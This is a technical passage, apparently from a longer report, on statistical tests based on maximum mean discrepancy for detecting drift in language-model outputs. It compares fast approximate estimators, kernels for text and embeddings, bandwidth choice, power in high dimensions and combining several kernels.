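One short calculation covers all of these estimators. Fix xᵢ and yᵢ, and average hᵢⱼ over the other two outputs. If the model has not changed, xⱼ and yⱼ have the same distribution, so their terms cancel and the average is zero. It follows that two comparisons are uncorrelated even when they share outputs. The variance of an average of L distinct comparisons is therefore exactly

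$$\frac{\zeta_2}{L},$$

where ζ₂ is the variance of a single comparison, as in Sutherland's formula. It makes no difference which comparisons the monitor chooses. To stand out from this noise, a squared MMD has to be some multiple of √(ζ₂/L). This is the common rule for all these methods: L comparisons can detect a squared MMD of order L^(−1/2), or an MMD of order L^(−1/4).

The constant is easy to find when the comparisons are spread over many outputs, because the estimate then follows a bell curve. At a level of 5% and a power of 80%, the squared MMD must be about 1.64 + 0.84 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations, which gives

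$$L \approx \frac{6.2\,\zeta_2}{\mathrm{MMD}^4}.$$

For a behaviour that occurs half the time, ζ₂ is 1, so detecting an MMD of 0.1 takes about 62,000 comparisons. The linear-time estimator needs 124,000 outputs per period to make that many, compared with 780 for the full test. Collecting 124,000 outputs would be very expensive for a monitor that pays for probe prompts, but a company with a million outputs a day already has enough. Halving the detectable MMD takes 16 times as many comparisons, and detecting an MMD of 0.01 takes about 620 million.

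The full test follows the same rule, since it makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons and can detect an MMD of order n^(−1/2). It needs more comparisons to detect a given MMD, about 304,000 for 0.1, because once the model has changed, comparisons that share outputs are correlated and add less information. If outputs are plentiful and computing is scarce, spreading the comparisons over many outputs is therefore better than making every possible comparison within a small subsample. The table shows how large this advantage is with a million outputs per period, again for a behaviour that starts at 50%.

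| Estimator | Similarities computed | Smallest detectable MMD | Equivalent rise from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, on 1,000 random outputs per period | 2 million | 0.089 | 6.3 points |
| Linear-time, on all outputs | 2 million | 0.059 | 4.2 points |
| Full, on 31,600 random outputs per period | 2 billion | 0.016 | 1.1 points |
| Block, with blocks of 1,000 | 2 billion | 0.011 | 0.8 points |
| Full, on all outputs | 2 trillion | 0.0028 | 0.2 points |

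For the same number of similarities, spreading the comparisons reduces the smallest detectable MMD by about a third. This helps, but no choice of pairs is nearly as sensitive as the full test. Cutting computation by a factor of a thousand makes the smallest detectable change about four times as large, and cutting it by a factor of a million makes it about twenty times as large.

Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey (2023), in *Compress Then Test*, proved that for any significance level and target power, there is a constant c such that the block test has less than the target power whenever MMD is at most c/(Bn)^(1/4), and the incomplete test does whenever MMD is at most c/L^(1/4). To detect an MMD of order n^(−1/2), as the full test can, B must grow in proportion to n, or L in proportion to n², and either makes the running time quadratic again. Their proof for incomplete tests assumes that L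 grows in proportion to n, but the variance calculation above leads to the same conclusion for larger L.

### Thresholds for incomplete comparisons

An ordinary permutation test needs new similarities for each shuffle, because shuffling the pooled outputs brings together outputs that the monitor never compared. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Schrab and colleagues that avoids this by fixing the pairs in advance and using a "wild bootstrap", which randomly swaps xᵢ with yᵢ. The comparison hᵢⱼ is the inner product of φ(xᵢ) − φ(yᵢ) and φ(xⱼ) − φ(yⱼ), so a swap at i only reverses its sign. The monitor can draw a random sign εᵢ for each i, average εᵢεⱼhᵢⱼ over the comparisons it has already made, and repeat. If the model has not changed, the swaps do not change the joint distribution, so the test has the correct level at any sample size.

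Taking the threshold from the bell curve is quicker. In Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' experiments, tests that did so raised too many false alarms when B or L was large, since the bell curve is then a poor approximation. As the number of comparisons approaches the maximum, the subsampled estimate becomes skewed like the full estimate.

For block tests, Zaremba and colleagues proposed blocks of √n outputs, with the same block size for both samples. According to *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), this design suits only samples of equal size and can lose power by wasting observations. The paper's own test allows a different block size for each sample and shuffles outputs only within blocks. A monitor with ten times as many reference outputs as recent ones could then put 1,000 reference outputs and 100 recent ones in each block.

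### Random Fourier features

Another group of methods keeps every output but shortens its feature vector. With only ℓ coordinates per vector, the monitor can go through the outputs once, keep a running average for each period, and then measure the distance between the two averages. The computation grows in proportion to nℓ, but the result still includes every pairwise comparison, because the squared distance between the averages expands into a sum over all pairs.

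Random Fourier features do this for a kernel that depends only on x − y, such as the Gaussian. By a theorem of Bochner, such a kernel, scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, is an average of cosines:

$$k(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_\omega \cos\big(\omega^\top (x - y)\big).$$

The distribution of the random frequency ω depends on the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, each coordinate of ω is normal with standard deviation 1/σ. The monitor draws R frequencies once and represents each output x by the R values of cos(ωᵣᵀx) and the R values of sin(ωᵣᵀx), all divided by √R. The inner product of two such vectors is an average of R cosines, which approximates the kernel.

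With R features, the monitor checks only R randomly drawn frequencies, so it can miss a change confined to a small share of frequencies. Let D(ω) be the squared distance between the two periods' average values of cos(ωᵀx) and sin(ωᵀx). D lies between 0 and 4, and squared MMD is its average over all frequencies. If a change affects all frequencies about equally, a few are enough to detect it. But if D is 1 at 1% of the frequencies and 0 elsewhere, MMD is 0.1, and a monitor with 100 frequencies has a 37% chance of missing all the affected ones. It then cannot detect the change, however many outputs it uses. With 500 frequencies, the chance of missing them all is below 1%.

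Choi and Kim showed that for any fixed number of features R, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions for which the power stays barely above the false-alarm rate however large the samples grow, even if the kernel is characteristic. Letting R grow with the sample size removes the problem, and for any one fixed change, R can grow arbitrarily slowly. R must grow faster to match the full test against every change of a given MMD. Choi and Kim proved that R = n is enough, which agrees with the example above, because a change with squared MMD near the detection limit of 1/n may affect only about one frequency in n. Earlier analyses required about n² features, but computing even n features for n outputs again takes quadratic time.

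Faster guarantees require assumptions about the change. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance and differ only in their means, a fixed number of features is enough and the test runs in linear time. If the outputs have probability densities on a bounded region, and the difference between the densities is smooth enough, the test reaches the best possible rate in less than quadratic time, with the change measured instead by the ordinary squared difference between densities. The smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives, must exceed a quarter of the number of dimensions. For embeddings with 768 coordinates, nobody could check this assumption, because it requires more than 192 derivatives.

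In simulations with 1,000 observations per sample, Choi and Kim found that 200 random frequencies matched the power of the full test in most settings, including small shifts in one-dimensional distributions and mixtures of handwritten digit images. High-dimensional Gaussian data required 1,000 frequencies. With the number of frequencies fixed, the power of the random-feature test fell faster than that of an incomplete U-statistic as the dimension increased, but it also rose faster as the sample size increased at a fixed dimension. A team monitoring text embeddings therefore has reason to use many frequencies, though doing so saves little time when samples are small. For two samples of 250, the computation took 0.007 seconds with 1,000 frequencies and 0.009 seconds for the exact statistic.

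### The Nyström approximation

Random Fourier features require outputs to be vectors and the kernel to depend on x − y, so they can't approximate a kernel that compares strings directly. The Nyström approximation works with any kernel because it builds its features from the data.

The monitor picks ℓ outputs z₁, …, z_ℓ as landmarks and projects both mean embeddings onto the span of the landmarks' feature vectors. With K_Z the ℓ × ℓ matrix of similarities among the landmarks, each output gets the features

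$$\tilde{\varphi}(x) = K_Z^{-1/2}\begin{pmatrix} k(z_1, x) \\ \vdots \\ k(z_\ell, x) \end{pmatrix},$$

and the estimate is the distance between the two averages:

$$\hat{\Psi} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \tilde{\varphi}(x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \tilde{\varphi}(y_j) \right\rVert.$$

If K_Z has no inverse, the estimate uses a pseudo-inverse. A projection never lengthens a vector, so for a given pair of samples this estimate never exceeds the exact biased estimate.

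In the refusal example, two landmarks, one refusal and one ordinary reply, are enough to match the full MMD estimate exactly. The features are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). Real text varies in many more ways, and the number of landmarks needed depends on how many of them matter.

Chatalic and colleagues turned this estimate into a permutation test that goes through the data once:

1. Pool the N = m + n outputs and draw ℓ landmarks from the pool.
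2. Give every reference output the weight 1/m and every recent output the weight −1/n. Make P shuffled copies of this list of weights.
3. For each output in turn, compute its features and add them to P + 1 running totals, one for the true weights and one for each shuffled copy, multiplied by the output's weight in that copy.
4. Take the length of each total, and raise an alarm if the length for the true weights ranks high enough among the P + 1 values, with a random decision in case of a tie.

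The monitor needs to store the features of only one output at a time. With a million outputs per period and √N ≈ 1,414 landmarks, it computes about 2.8 billion similarities, about 700 times fewer than the full test. With 199 shuffles, it holds about 283,000 numbers in its running totals.

Drawing the landmarks from the pool ensures that shuffling the outputs does not change the landmarks' distribution. Chatalic and colleagues used this condition to prove that the test's level, or false-alarm rate, is exact. An earlier version of the approximation drew landmarks from each sample separately. It performed similarly in practice but does not satisfy the condition.

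### Which landmarks, and how many

The simplest way to choose landmarks is to draw them uniformly at random, but common kinds of reply then take most of the places. The alternative is to draw each output with probability proportional to its leverage score,

$$\left(K(K + \lambda N I)^{-1}\right)_{ii},$$

where K is the matrix of all pairwise similarities, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The score is high for outputs that resemble few others. Suppose that replies fall into groups, with similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups. A reply in a group of c then has a score of 1/(c + λN). With λN = 70, a group of 80 replies gets about half as many landmarks as a group of 10,000, although it is 125 times smaller. This suits a monitor looking for rare faults, because a new kind of reply is more likely to have a landmark of its own. Computing the scores exactly would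 require the very matrix that the method is meant to avoid, so Chatalic and colleagues use fast approximations.

Their main theorem concerns the spread of the feature vectors over directions. Rank the directions by how much of the feature vectors' average squared length lies along each, and suppose that the i-th value falls at least as fast as i^(−1/γ), for some γ between 0 and 1. A small γ means that a few directions account for nearly everything. With leverage scores, a number of landmarks of order

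$$N^{\gamma} \log N$$

is then enough for the test to detect any MMD above a constant times min(m, n)^(−1/2), the same rate as the full test and the best possible one. Skipping pairs cannot achieve this in less than quadratic time.

How much computing time the method saves depends on γ, which nobody appears to have measured for the outputs of language models. At γ = 1/2, the number of landmarks, ℓ, grows as √N log N. At γ = 1, ℓ exceeds the number of outputs, so the method saves nothing. Two supporting calculations can eliminate the saving at smaller values of γ. Inverting the landmark matrix takes time proportional to ℓ³, which grows faster than the N² of the full MMD once γ exceeds 2/3. The leverage-score routine used in the experiments takes time proportional to Nℓ², which grows faster than N² once γ reaches 1/2, although faster routines exist.

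Leverage scores may not always be necessary. In *Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization for Arbitrary Uncertain Inputs*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) used a Nyström estimate of MMD with uniformly sampled landmarks to compare uncertain inputs in an optimisation problem. They state that about √m log m landmarks keep the error at order m^(−1/2) "under mild conditions". Chatalic and colleagues, however, say that uniform sampling typically needs many landmarks or strong smoothness assumptions to reach that rate. Both claims can be right, because how mild the conditions are depends on the data.

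Work on a related test, the kernel Stein discrepancy, gives some independent support for the approach. This test compares a sample with a known distribution instead of with a second sample. Kalinke, Szabó and Sriperumbudur (2026) proved in *Nyström Kernel Stein Discrepancy Tests* that a Nyström version detects changes at the same rate as the quadratic-time version. They set the threshold with a bootstrap instead of permutations, so the result doesn't depend on the details of Chatalic and colleagues' procedure.

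### An error bound that cannot serve as a threshold

Behind the theorem is an explicit bound on the error of the estimate. For a kernel with values up to 1 and enough landmarks, the difference between the true MMD and the Nyström estimate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$10\sqrt{\ln(8/\delta)}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

For 10,000 outputs per period and 95% confidence, this is 10 × 2.25 × 0.02 ≈ 0.45. Two feature vectors under such a kernel are usually at most √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so an error of 0.45 would make the estimate nearly useless.

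The actual error is far smaller than the bound. If the model has not changed and two independent outputs have an average similarity of 0.6, the exact biased estimate is typically about 0.009. The Nyström estimate cannot be higher than the exact one, and the true MMD is zero, so the typical error is at most 0.009, one fiftieth of the bound. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every pair of distributions that meets the conditions, and because each step of its proof loosens it further. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 20 million outputs per period.

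The bound shows how the error shrinks as the samples grow, but a monitor that used it as an alarm threshold would miss almost all drift. Even Gretton and colleagues' distribution-free threshold for the exact statistic is only about 0.049 at this sample size. A permutation test avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing how far the estimate is from the true MMD. It compares the estimate with others computed from shuffled versions of the same outputs, using the same landmarks. If the landmarks represent some kinds of reply badly, they do so in the shuffled data too, and the threshold adjusts. Poor landmarks can therefore reduce the test's power, but they cannot cause extra false alarms.

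The theorem's landmark count is also conservative. For 20,000 pooled outputs, it would require about 2,600 landmarks at 95% confidence, assuming γ = 1/2, exact leverage scores and a value of 1 for an unknown constant in the formula. Chatalic and colleagues' experiments often used √N landmarks, which would be about 141 here.

### Coresets

A third way to save work is to replace each sample with a small, carefully chosen subset, called a coreset. The mean embedding of a random subset of 1,000 outputs out of a million typically differs from the full sample's by about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03. A good coreset of similar size can come much closer, because its members' deviations offset one another.

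*Compress Then Test* builds coresets by repeated halving. It takes the outputs two at a time and sends one to each half, favoring the assignment that keeps the two halves' mean embeddings close. It then improves the better half by swapping in outputs that bring it closer to the original, and repeats this on the result. From a sample of n outputs, it keeps 2^g √n, where the user sets the compression level g.

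The complete test first divides each sample into bins and compresses each bin into a coreset. To set the threshold, it shuffles whole coresets between the two periods without changing their contents, so the monitor can store the average similarity between every two coresets and reuse those numbers in each shuffle. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that the test's level is exact and that 19 shuffles are enough for good power at a level of 5%, where earlier theory required more than 2,600.

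For distributions whose tails fall off at least exponentially, the test detects an MMD of order n^(−1/2) in time that is linear except for a factor that depends on the dimension d. For Gaussian and similar kernels, the guaranteed error contains log n raised to the power (3d + 5)/2. This exponent is 17.5 for ten dimensions and about 1,155 for 768, so the guarantee of nearly linear time is of no practical use for text embeddings. A separate bound for any distribution and dimension guarantees only that the trade-off between running time and detectable MMD is no worse than for block and incomplete tests.

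In practice the test did much better than that. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues used two samples of 262,144 observations each, divided into 32 bins of 16,384. In one experiment, the samples came from ten-dimensional Gaussians whose means were only 0.012 apart. In another, they were small images of handwritten characters, and the share of one class differed by one percentage point. At compression level 3, which reduced each bin to 1,024 observations, the test had the same power as the quadratic-time tests and ran 200 times faster. Computing random Fourier features on the coresets instead of the full samples was 5 to 20 times faster than using either method alone.

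### Approximate and exact tests side by side

Chatalic and colleagues compared their Nyström test with random Fourier features and with Compress Then Test on three problems. They used a Gaussian kernel, a 5% significance level and 199 shuffles, and estimated power from 400 repetitions.

The simplest problem used synthetic three-dimensional Gaussian data, with 2,500 observations per sample. The correlation between coordinates was 0.5 in one sample and between 0.51 and 0.66 in the other. Each coordinate had the same mean and variance in both samples, so a monitor that checked one coordinate at a time would not have detected the difference.

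The other two used simulated particle collisions, and their structure closely resembles that of a partly faulty service. One sample contained only background events, the kind that established physics predicts. The second sample mixed background events with events from a hypothetical new process. New events made up 5% of the mixture in the Susy dataset, which has eight measurements per event, and 20% in the Higgs dataset, which has 14. The tests of power against computing time used 24,000 Susy events and 40,000 Higgs events.

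For a given computing time, the Nyström test had about the same power as random Fourier features and more than Compress Then Test on all three problems. The number of features ranged from 14 to 1,540. In further runs, Chatalic and colleagues fixed it at √N, which is about 155 for the largest Susy comparison and 200 for the Higgs one, and varied the sample size or the correlation. On the synthetic data, false-alarm rates over 1,000 repetitions were 4.4% for Compress Then Test and for the Nyström test with either kind of landmark, and 4.9% for random Fourier features, all consistent with 5%.

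The comparison with exact MMD is the most direct evidence on lost accuracy. At sample sizes small enough for the full computation, Chatalic and colleagues found that the approximation lost no power. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only data with at most 14 dimensions and the sample sizes at which approximation is least needed. For larger samples, the case for the approximation depends on the theorem, which requires a fast enough decay.

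Chatalic and colleagues' finding on Compress Then Test differs from that of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, who found it about equal to random Fourier features. Different experimental settings may explain this. Compression has a fixed overhead that is worthwhile only for large samples, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' samples were more than ten times as large. Chatalic and colleagues also used about √n bins per sample, or about 125 for 20,000 events, compared with 16 in the original experiments, and comparing coresets takes longer with more bins. Neither study shows which method is best for a million outputs.

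### A check on data shaped like embeddings

Kernels usually compare language-model outputs as embeddings, which have hundreds of coordinates, far more than the physics data. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Yang, 2026), which describes a design for a monitoring system, compared approximate and exact MMD on synthetic vectors with 768 coordinates, a common size for embeddings. Each group had 500 vectors, and the approximation used 500 random Fourier features.

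| Scenario | Approximate MMD | Exact MMD | Approximate p-value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.700 | 0.980 |
| Mild drift | 0.068 | 0.056 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Severe drift | 0.264 | 0.266 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The two methods reached the same decision in all three scenarios, but without drift the approximate MMD was 0.039 and the exact MMD was zero. Yang attributes this gap to the random projection. A better explanation is that the approximate statistic is a biased estimate, while the exact values were presumably unbiased estimates with negative results set to zero. Yang set the kernel's width to the median distance between vectors, and in 768 dimensions nearly all distances are close to the median, so the average similarity is about e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61. The biased estimate of the squared MMD then has an expected value of (2/500) × (1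 − 0.61) ≈ 0.0016, which corresponds to an MMD of 0.040. Adding the same 0.0016 to the square of the exact value for mild drift and taking the square root gives 0.069, which is also close to the reported figure. The bias would also explain why the gap persisted when Yang varied the number of features from 50 to 1,000. A team that switched from one estimator to the other could easily mistake the resulting jump in MMD for drift.

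The agreement on decisions is weak evidence that little accuracy is lost. Both drifts were so large that each test gave a p-value below 0.001, so a much worse approximation would have reached the same decisions. A more informative check would use a change that the exact test detects about 80% of the time and count how often the approximation detects it. Yang also created the drift by shifting the mean, which is close to the case in which Choi and Kim proved that a fixed number of random features is enough. Real embeddings form clusters by topic, language and style, and a fault may affect only one cluster.

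The approximation also saved little computation at this size. Computing 500 features for 1,000 vectors takes about as many multiplications as computing the 500,000 distinct similarities among them, and the approximate test with its shuffles took roughly half a second. With a million vectors per group, computing the same 500 features would take about 2,000 times less computation than the full set of similarities, but Yang's experiment has no exact result at that scale to check the approximation against.

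## Which changes can a given kernel see?

A monitor can detect only changes that alter its kernel's similarity scores, however accurately it computes MMD. With a characteristic kernel, every change alters these scores, but the effect may be too small to notice.

The exact-match kernel is an extreme case. It is 1 if two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise, and its squared MMD is

$$\sum_v \big(P(v) - Q(v)\big)^2,$$

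which is zero only if every output v has the same probability in both periods. Suppose a model answers a prompt with one of a million equally likely texts, and after an update it answers with one of a million entirely different texts. Squared MMD is then two millionths, and MMD is about 0.0014. If the monitor collects 250 outputs from each period, there is a 94% chance that no two of them are identical. Every similarity between different outputs is then zero, every shuffle gives the same estimate, and the p-value is 1.

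A repeated text is also weak evidence, because shuffling puts both copies in the same period about half the time. An alarm at the 5% level needs at least five repeats, and an 80% chance of seeing that many requires about 2,600 outputs per period. Anyone reading the replies would notice the change far sooner. Real 50-token replies are usually more varied than this, so the kernel does even worse on them.

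### Kernels for strings, labels and embeddings

The Hamming kernel, which Gao and colleagues found most effective for text, compares two outputs position by position and counts the matching tokens. Outputs shorter than the maximum length L get a padding token at the end. If we divide the count by L, so that every output has a similarity of 1 with itself, squared MMD becomes

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{w}\big(P_i(w) - Q_i(w)\big)^2,$$

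where P_i(w) is the probability of token w at position i. The test therefore compares how often each token occurs at each position, and it misses any change in how tokens combine. Suppose half of a model's replies are "Yes, allowed" and half are "No, forbidden". If an update changes them to "Yes, forbidden" and "No, allowed", again half each, the frequencies at both positions stay the same and MMD is zero.

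The all-substrings kernel counts how often each run of consecutive tokens occurs in each of two outputs, multiplies the two counts, and adds up the products over all runs. It is characteristic and would detect the new combinations, but it takes a lot of computation. It also gives long and repetitive outputs a lot of weight. A text of 50 different tokens has a similarity of 1,275 with itself, while one token repeated 50 times has 42,925. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two outputs' self-similarities removes this imbalance.

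Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel based on the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It was less powerful than the Hamming kernel, which may be because its similarity, e raised to minus the edit distance, falls so quickly. Two texts that are five edits apart have a similarity of 0.007, and at 40 edits it is practically zero, so on long replies this kernel is almost the same as the exact-match kernel.

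For outputs that fall into categories, such as refusals or a choice of software tool, the natural choice is the equal-category kernel from the refusal example, which checks only whether two labels match. Exact matching is not a weakness when there are few categories, because labels repeat often. The kernel is characteristic for the categories, but its MMD stays at zero if outputs change only within a category.

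Sentence embeddings allow a comparison closer to meaning. A neural network called an encoder turns each output into a vector, and a Gaussian kernel compares the vectors a and b:

$$k(a, b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a - b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This kernel is characteristic for vectors, but the guarantee does not extend to texts if the encoder gives two different texts the same vector. Many encoders also cut off long inputs, so a change near the end of a long reply has no effect on the statistic. The Kernel Text Discrepancy in *Open CDLM* (2026), a squared MMD for judging text generators, keeps more detail than a single vector for the whole text. It uses both the final internal state of the language model GPT-2-large and how the states vary from token to token.

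### Six replies to one question

Suppose a model always answers the question "Is the bridge open?" with "The bridge is open to traffic", and an update makes it always give one of the five replies below. If every output has a similarity of 1 with itself, the MMD between the old and new replies is √(2 − 2k), where k is their similarity. This MMD ranges from 0 to 1.41. In the table, each word is a token, and capitals and punctuation are ignored. The Hamming kernel compares seven positions, the length of the longest reply. The categories are "open", "closed" and "refusal".

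| New reply | MMD, Hamming | MMD, all substrings | MMD, equal category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, the bridge is open to traffic | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0 |
| The bridge is now open to traffic | 1.07 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Cars can use the bridge again | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 |
| The bridge is closed to traffic | 0.53 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| I cannot help with that request | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Adding "Yes" at the start is the largest change under the Hamming kernel, because it moves every later word by one position and leaves no matches. It is the smallest change under the substring kernel, because the whole original sentence survives. Replacing "open" with "closed" reverses the meaning but is the smallest change under the Hamming kernel. An exact-match kernel would give 1.41 in every row.

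An insertion has less effect when replies vary. If the word at a late position is equally likely to be any of 1,000 words, that position can add at most 0.002 to the double sum in the Hamming formula, compared with up to 2 for an opening word that never varied. A new stock opening is therefore easy to detect mainly because of the first few positions.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice matters with real models. They kept the weights of five open-weight models fixed and added one of three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The Hamming test raised an alarm in 10 of the 15 cases, including three of the five where the system prompt was only a space. Their own test offered the models several tools that do the same job and applied an equal-category kernel to the choices. It raised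 an alarm in one case, where the long prompt changed the format of a model's tool calls. The two tests also used different prompts, so the kernel may not explain the whole difference.

Wang and colleagues count all 11 alarms as false because they want to know whether a provider has substituted another model. But a changed system prompt is a valid reason for an alarm when monitoring behavioural drift, and by that standard the Hamming test did better. The better kernel depends on whether the monitor's owner wants to be alerted to such changes.

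### Comparing answers to the same prompt

All these kernels compare outputs, but an observation also includes its prompt. Gao and colleagues multiply the output kernel by a factor that is 1 if the two prompts are the same and 0 otherwise. Each prompt then has its own block of coordinates in the feature space, and squared MMD splits into separate comparisons:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \sum_u \pi(u)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}_u^2,$$

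where MMD_u compares the two periods' outputs for prompt u alone.

The factor matters when changes on different prompts offset each other. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one question and "no" to another, and an update reverses both answers. Half of all outputs are still "yes", so a kernel that ignores the prompts gives an MMD of zero. With the factor, the difference on each prompt is the largest possible. After an alarm, Wang and colleagues also use the separate terms to find which tasks contributed most.

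The factor makes a change harder to detect when the change is the same on every prompt. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 10% to 15% on each of 25 probe prompts. A test that pools the prompts needs about 680 outputs per period, as before. With the factor, a chi-squared calculation gives about 2,000 outputs, because there is chance variation in 25 separate comparisons.

In live traffic, users seldom send exactly the same prompt, so the factor is zero for nearly every pair and the test fails for the same reason as exact matching. The monitor can replace the factor with a similarity between prompts, for example a Gaussian kernel on their embeddings, so that answers to similar prompts still count.

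### The width of a Gaussian kernel

The width σ, also called the bandwidth, determines which differences between embeddings affect a Gaussian kernel. If σ is much smaller than the usual distance between outputs, nearly all similarities are close to zero and the kernel behaves like exact match. If σ is very large, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖a − b‖²/(2σ²). When we put this into the formula for squared MMD, the spread of each period's embeddings cancels and only the means remain:

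$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(y)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where f(x) is the embedding of x. Andersson and Molén (2026), in *Finite-Probe Total-Variation Certificates for Finite-Basis Drifting Models*, prove a similar limit for a related quantity used to train generative models.

A large σ can make MMD much less sensitive to a change that leaves the mean the same. Suppose every output is the number 0 before an update. After the update, either all outputs move to 1, or half move to −1 and half to +1, which keeps the mean at 0. With σ = 1, MMD is 0.89 for the first change and 0.60 for the second. With σ = 10, it is 0.100 and 0.009. The second type of change would occur, for example, if a model began to give either very short or very long replies with the same average length as before.

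The median heuristic, the usual way to choose σ, sets it to the median distance between pairs of outputs in the pool. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya note that it does poorly when the two periods differ at a scale far from the median. Suppose a service covers many topics, replies on different topics are about 1 apart, and a fault moves each reply by 0.1 within its topic. The median is about 1, and with σ = 1 a reply and its faulty version have a similarity of 0.995. With σ = 0.1, the similarity would be 0.61. A monitor that compares outputs only within prompts should also take the median only over pairs that share a prompt. Otherwise σ mostly reflects differences between prompts, which the test never uses.

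Some theory supports the median heuristic. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) proves that when two high-dimensional distributions differ only in their means, the test's power does not depend on the kernel's width, provided the width is larger than the one the heuristic chooses. The test is then as powerful as tests designed to compare means. The result does not cover other kinds of change.

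*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) gives an example where the median heuristic fails even for differences in means. With Laplace-distributed data in d dimensions and a Laplace kernel, the median was of order √d, while widths of order d and above gave more power. However, the kernel in the proof sums the absolute differences between coordinates, while the median was taken over Euclidean distances. The median of the summed differences would have grown in proportion to d, as the better widths did. The example is therefore a reason to compute the median with the same distance that the kernel uses.

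Two recent applications to text depart from the standard recipe. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, uses the 25th percentile of the distances in a separate calibration set, which gives a narrower kernel than the median would. *Open CDLM* sets its scales from median distances in a separate collection of real texts and uses the same scales for every system it compares.

A monitor that plots MMD over time should also keep the width fixed, because recalculating it every day can make the plotted distance rise or fall. The permutation test stays valid when the width is calculated from the pooled outputs, since shuffling does not change the pool. The test can become invalid if the monitor calculates the width from the reference outputs alone and keeps it for every shuffle, because the width then depends on the original split but not on the shuffled ones.

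### Power in high dimensions

The power of an MMD test depends on the number of dimensions. Some researchers had believed otherwise because the error bounds for MMD estimates do not depend on it. Reddi and colleagues showed the dependence by comparing pairs of distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per output, stayed the same as they added dimensions. In one experiment, two Gaussians with unit variances had means that differed by 1 in a single coordinate. Power fell as the dimension rose, for every kernel width they tried. With the median heuristic, squared MMD shrank in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions.

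A Gaussian kernel of about the median width or wider has much the same power here as a test of means, so we can estimate the required sample sizes with a chi-squared calculation. At a 5% level and 80% power, detecting the shift takes about 16 outputs per period in one dimension, 33 in ten dimensions, and 205 in 768. The number grows roughly as √d. Ramdas and colleagues proved that no test can do better asymptotically when the coordinates are independent and equally variable, so this growth comes from not knowing where the change will occur.

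Changes in spread are much harder to detect. Reddi and colleagues also studied two Gaussians with variances of 4 and 1 in one coordinate. With the median heuristic, squared MMD shrinks as 1/d², and the number of outputs needed grows roughly as d^1.5. In 768 dimensions, the test needs more than 40,000 outputs per period, while someone who knew which coordinate to examine would need fewer than 20.

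Real embeddings are probably easier than this. Their coordinates are correlated, so the outputs vary mainly along fewer directions, and a fault may affect many coordinates at once. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) tested a Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic in up to 2,500 dimensions, using 250 observations per sample. It performed robustly when the variance changed in every coordinate, because each additional coordinate then adds evidence. They also compared research abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4, and the two groups were well separated in a sentence encoder's embedding space. Most of the tests they tried, including MMD, rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. Quantization would normally cause a much smaller difference.

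### Using several kernels at once

A team that doesn't know the scale of the next change can use several kernel widths. Choosing the one with the lowest p-value would raise the false-alarm rate, so the threshold has to allow for the choice. MMDAgg (Schrab et al., 2023) runs a test for each kernel and raises an alarm if any estimate exceeds its threshold. The thresholds are strict enough to keep the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level. MMD-FUSE (Biggs et al., 2023) combines the standardised estimates into one number close to their maximum and runs a single permutation test on it. Both methods use all the outputs for testing.

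Testing several kernel widths requires moderately more data. For ten kernels, the crudest correction is to test each at a level of 0.5% instead of 5%. In the refusal example, this increases the number of outputs needed per period from 680 to about 1,150. Neighbouring widths give similar estimates, so methods that account for their correlation need fewer outputs. The extra computation is small for Gaussian kernels on embeddings, because all widths use the same distances.

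Chatterjee and Bhattacharya put the estimates of squared MMD for the different kernels into a vector v and use

$$T = v^\top \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} v,$$

where Σ̂ estimates how the entries vary together when nothing has changed. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance of v from zero, which measures each deviation relative to its usual variation. Suppose two kernels' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both estimates are 2, then T is about 4.2. If one is 2 and the other 0, T is about 21, because such closely related estimates seldom disagree by chance. The statistic is therefore good at detecting a change that shows up at only one scale. It can also be large when some estimates are unusually low, which isn't a sign of drift, and the threshold must allow for that.

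In simulations, the combined test had more power than tests with a single median-width kernel across a range of changes and dimensions. It could also tell handwritten digits apart in much noisier images. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's theory assumes that no single output has a positive probability, which is false for text. A permutation test with Σ̂ computed from the pooled outputs would control false alarms without this assumption, though Chatterjee and Bhattacharya found that their own way of setting the threshold was faster.

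### Learning a kernel

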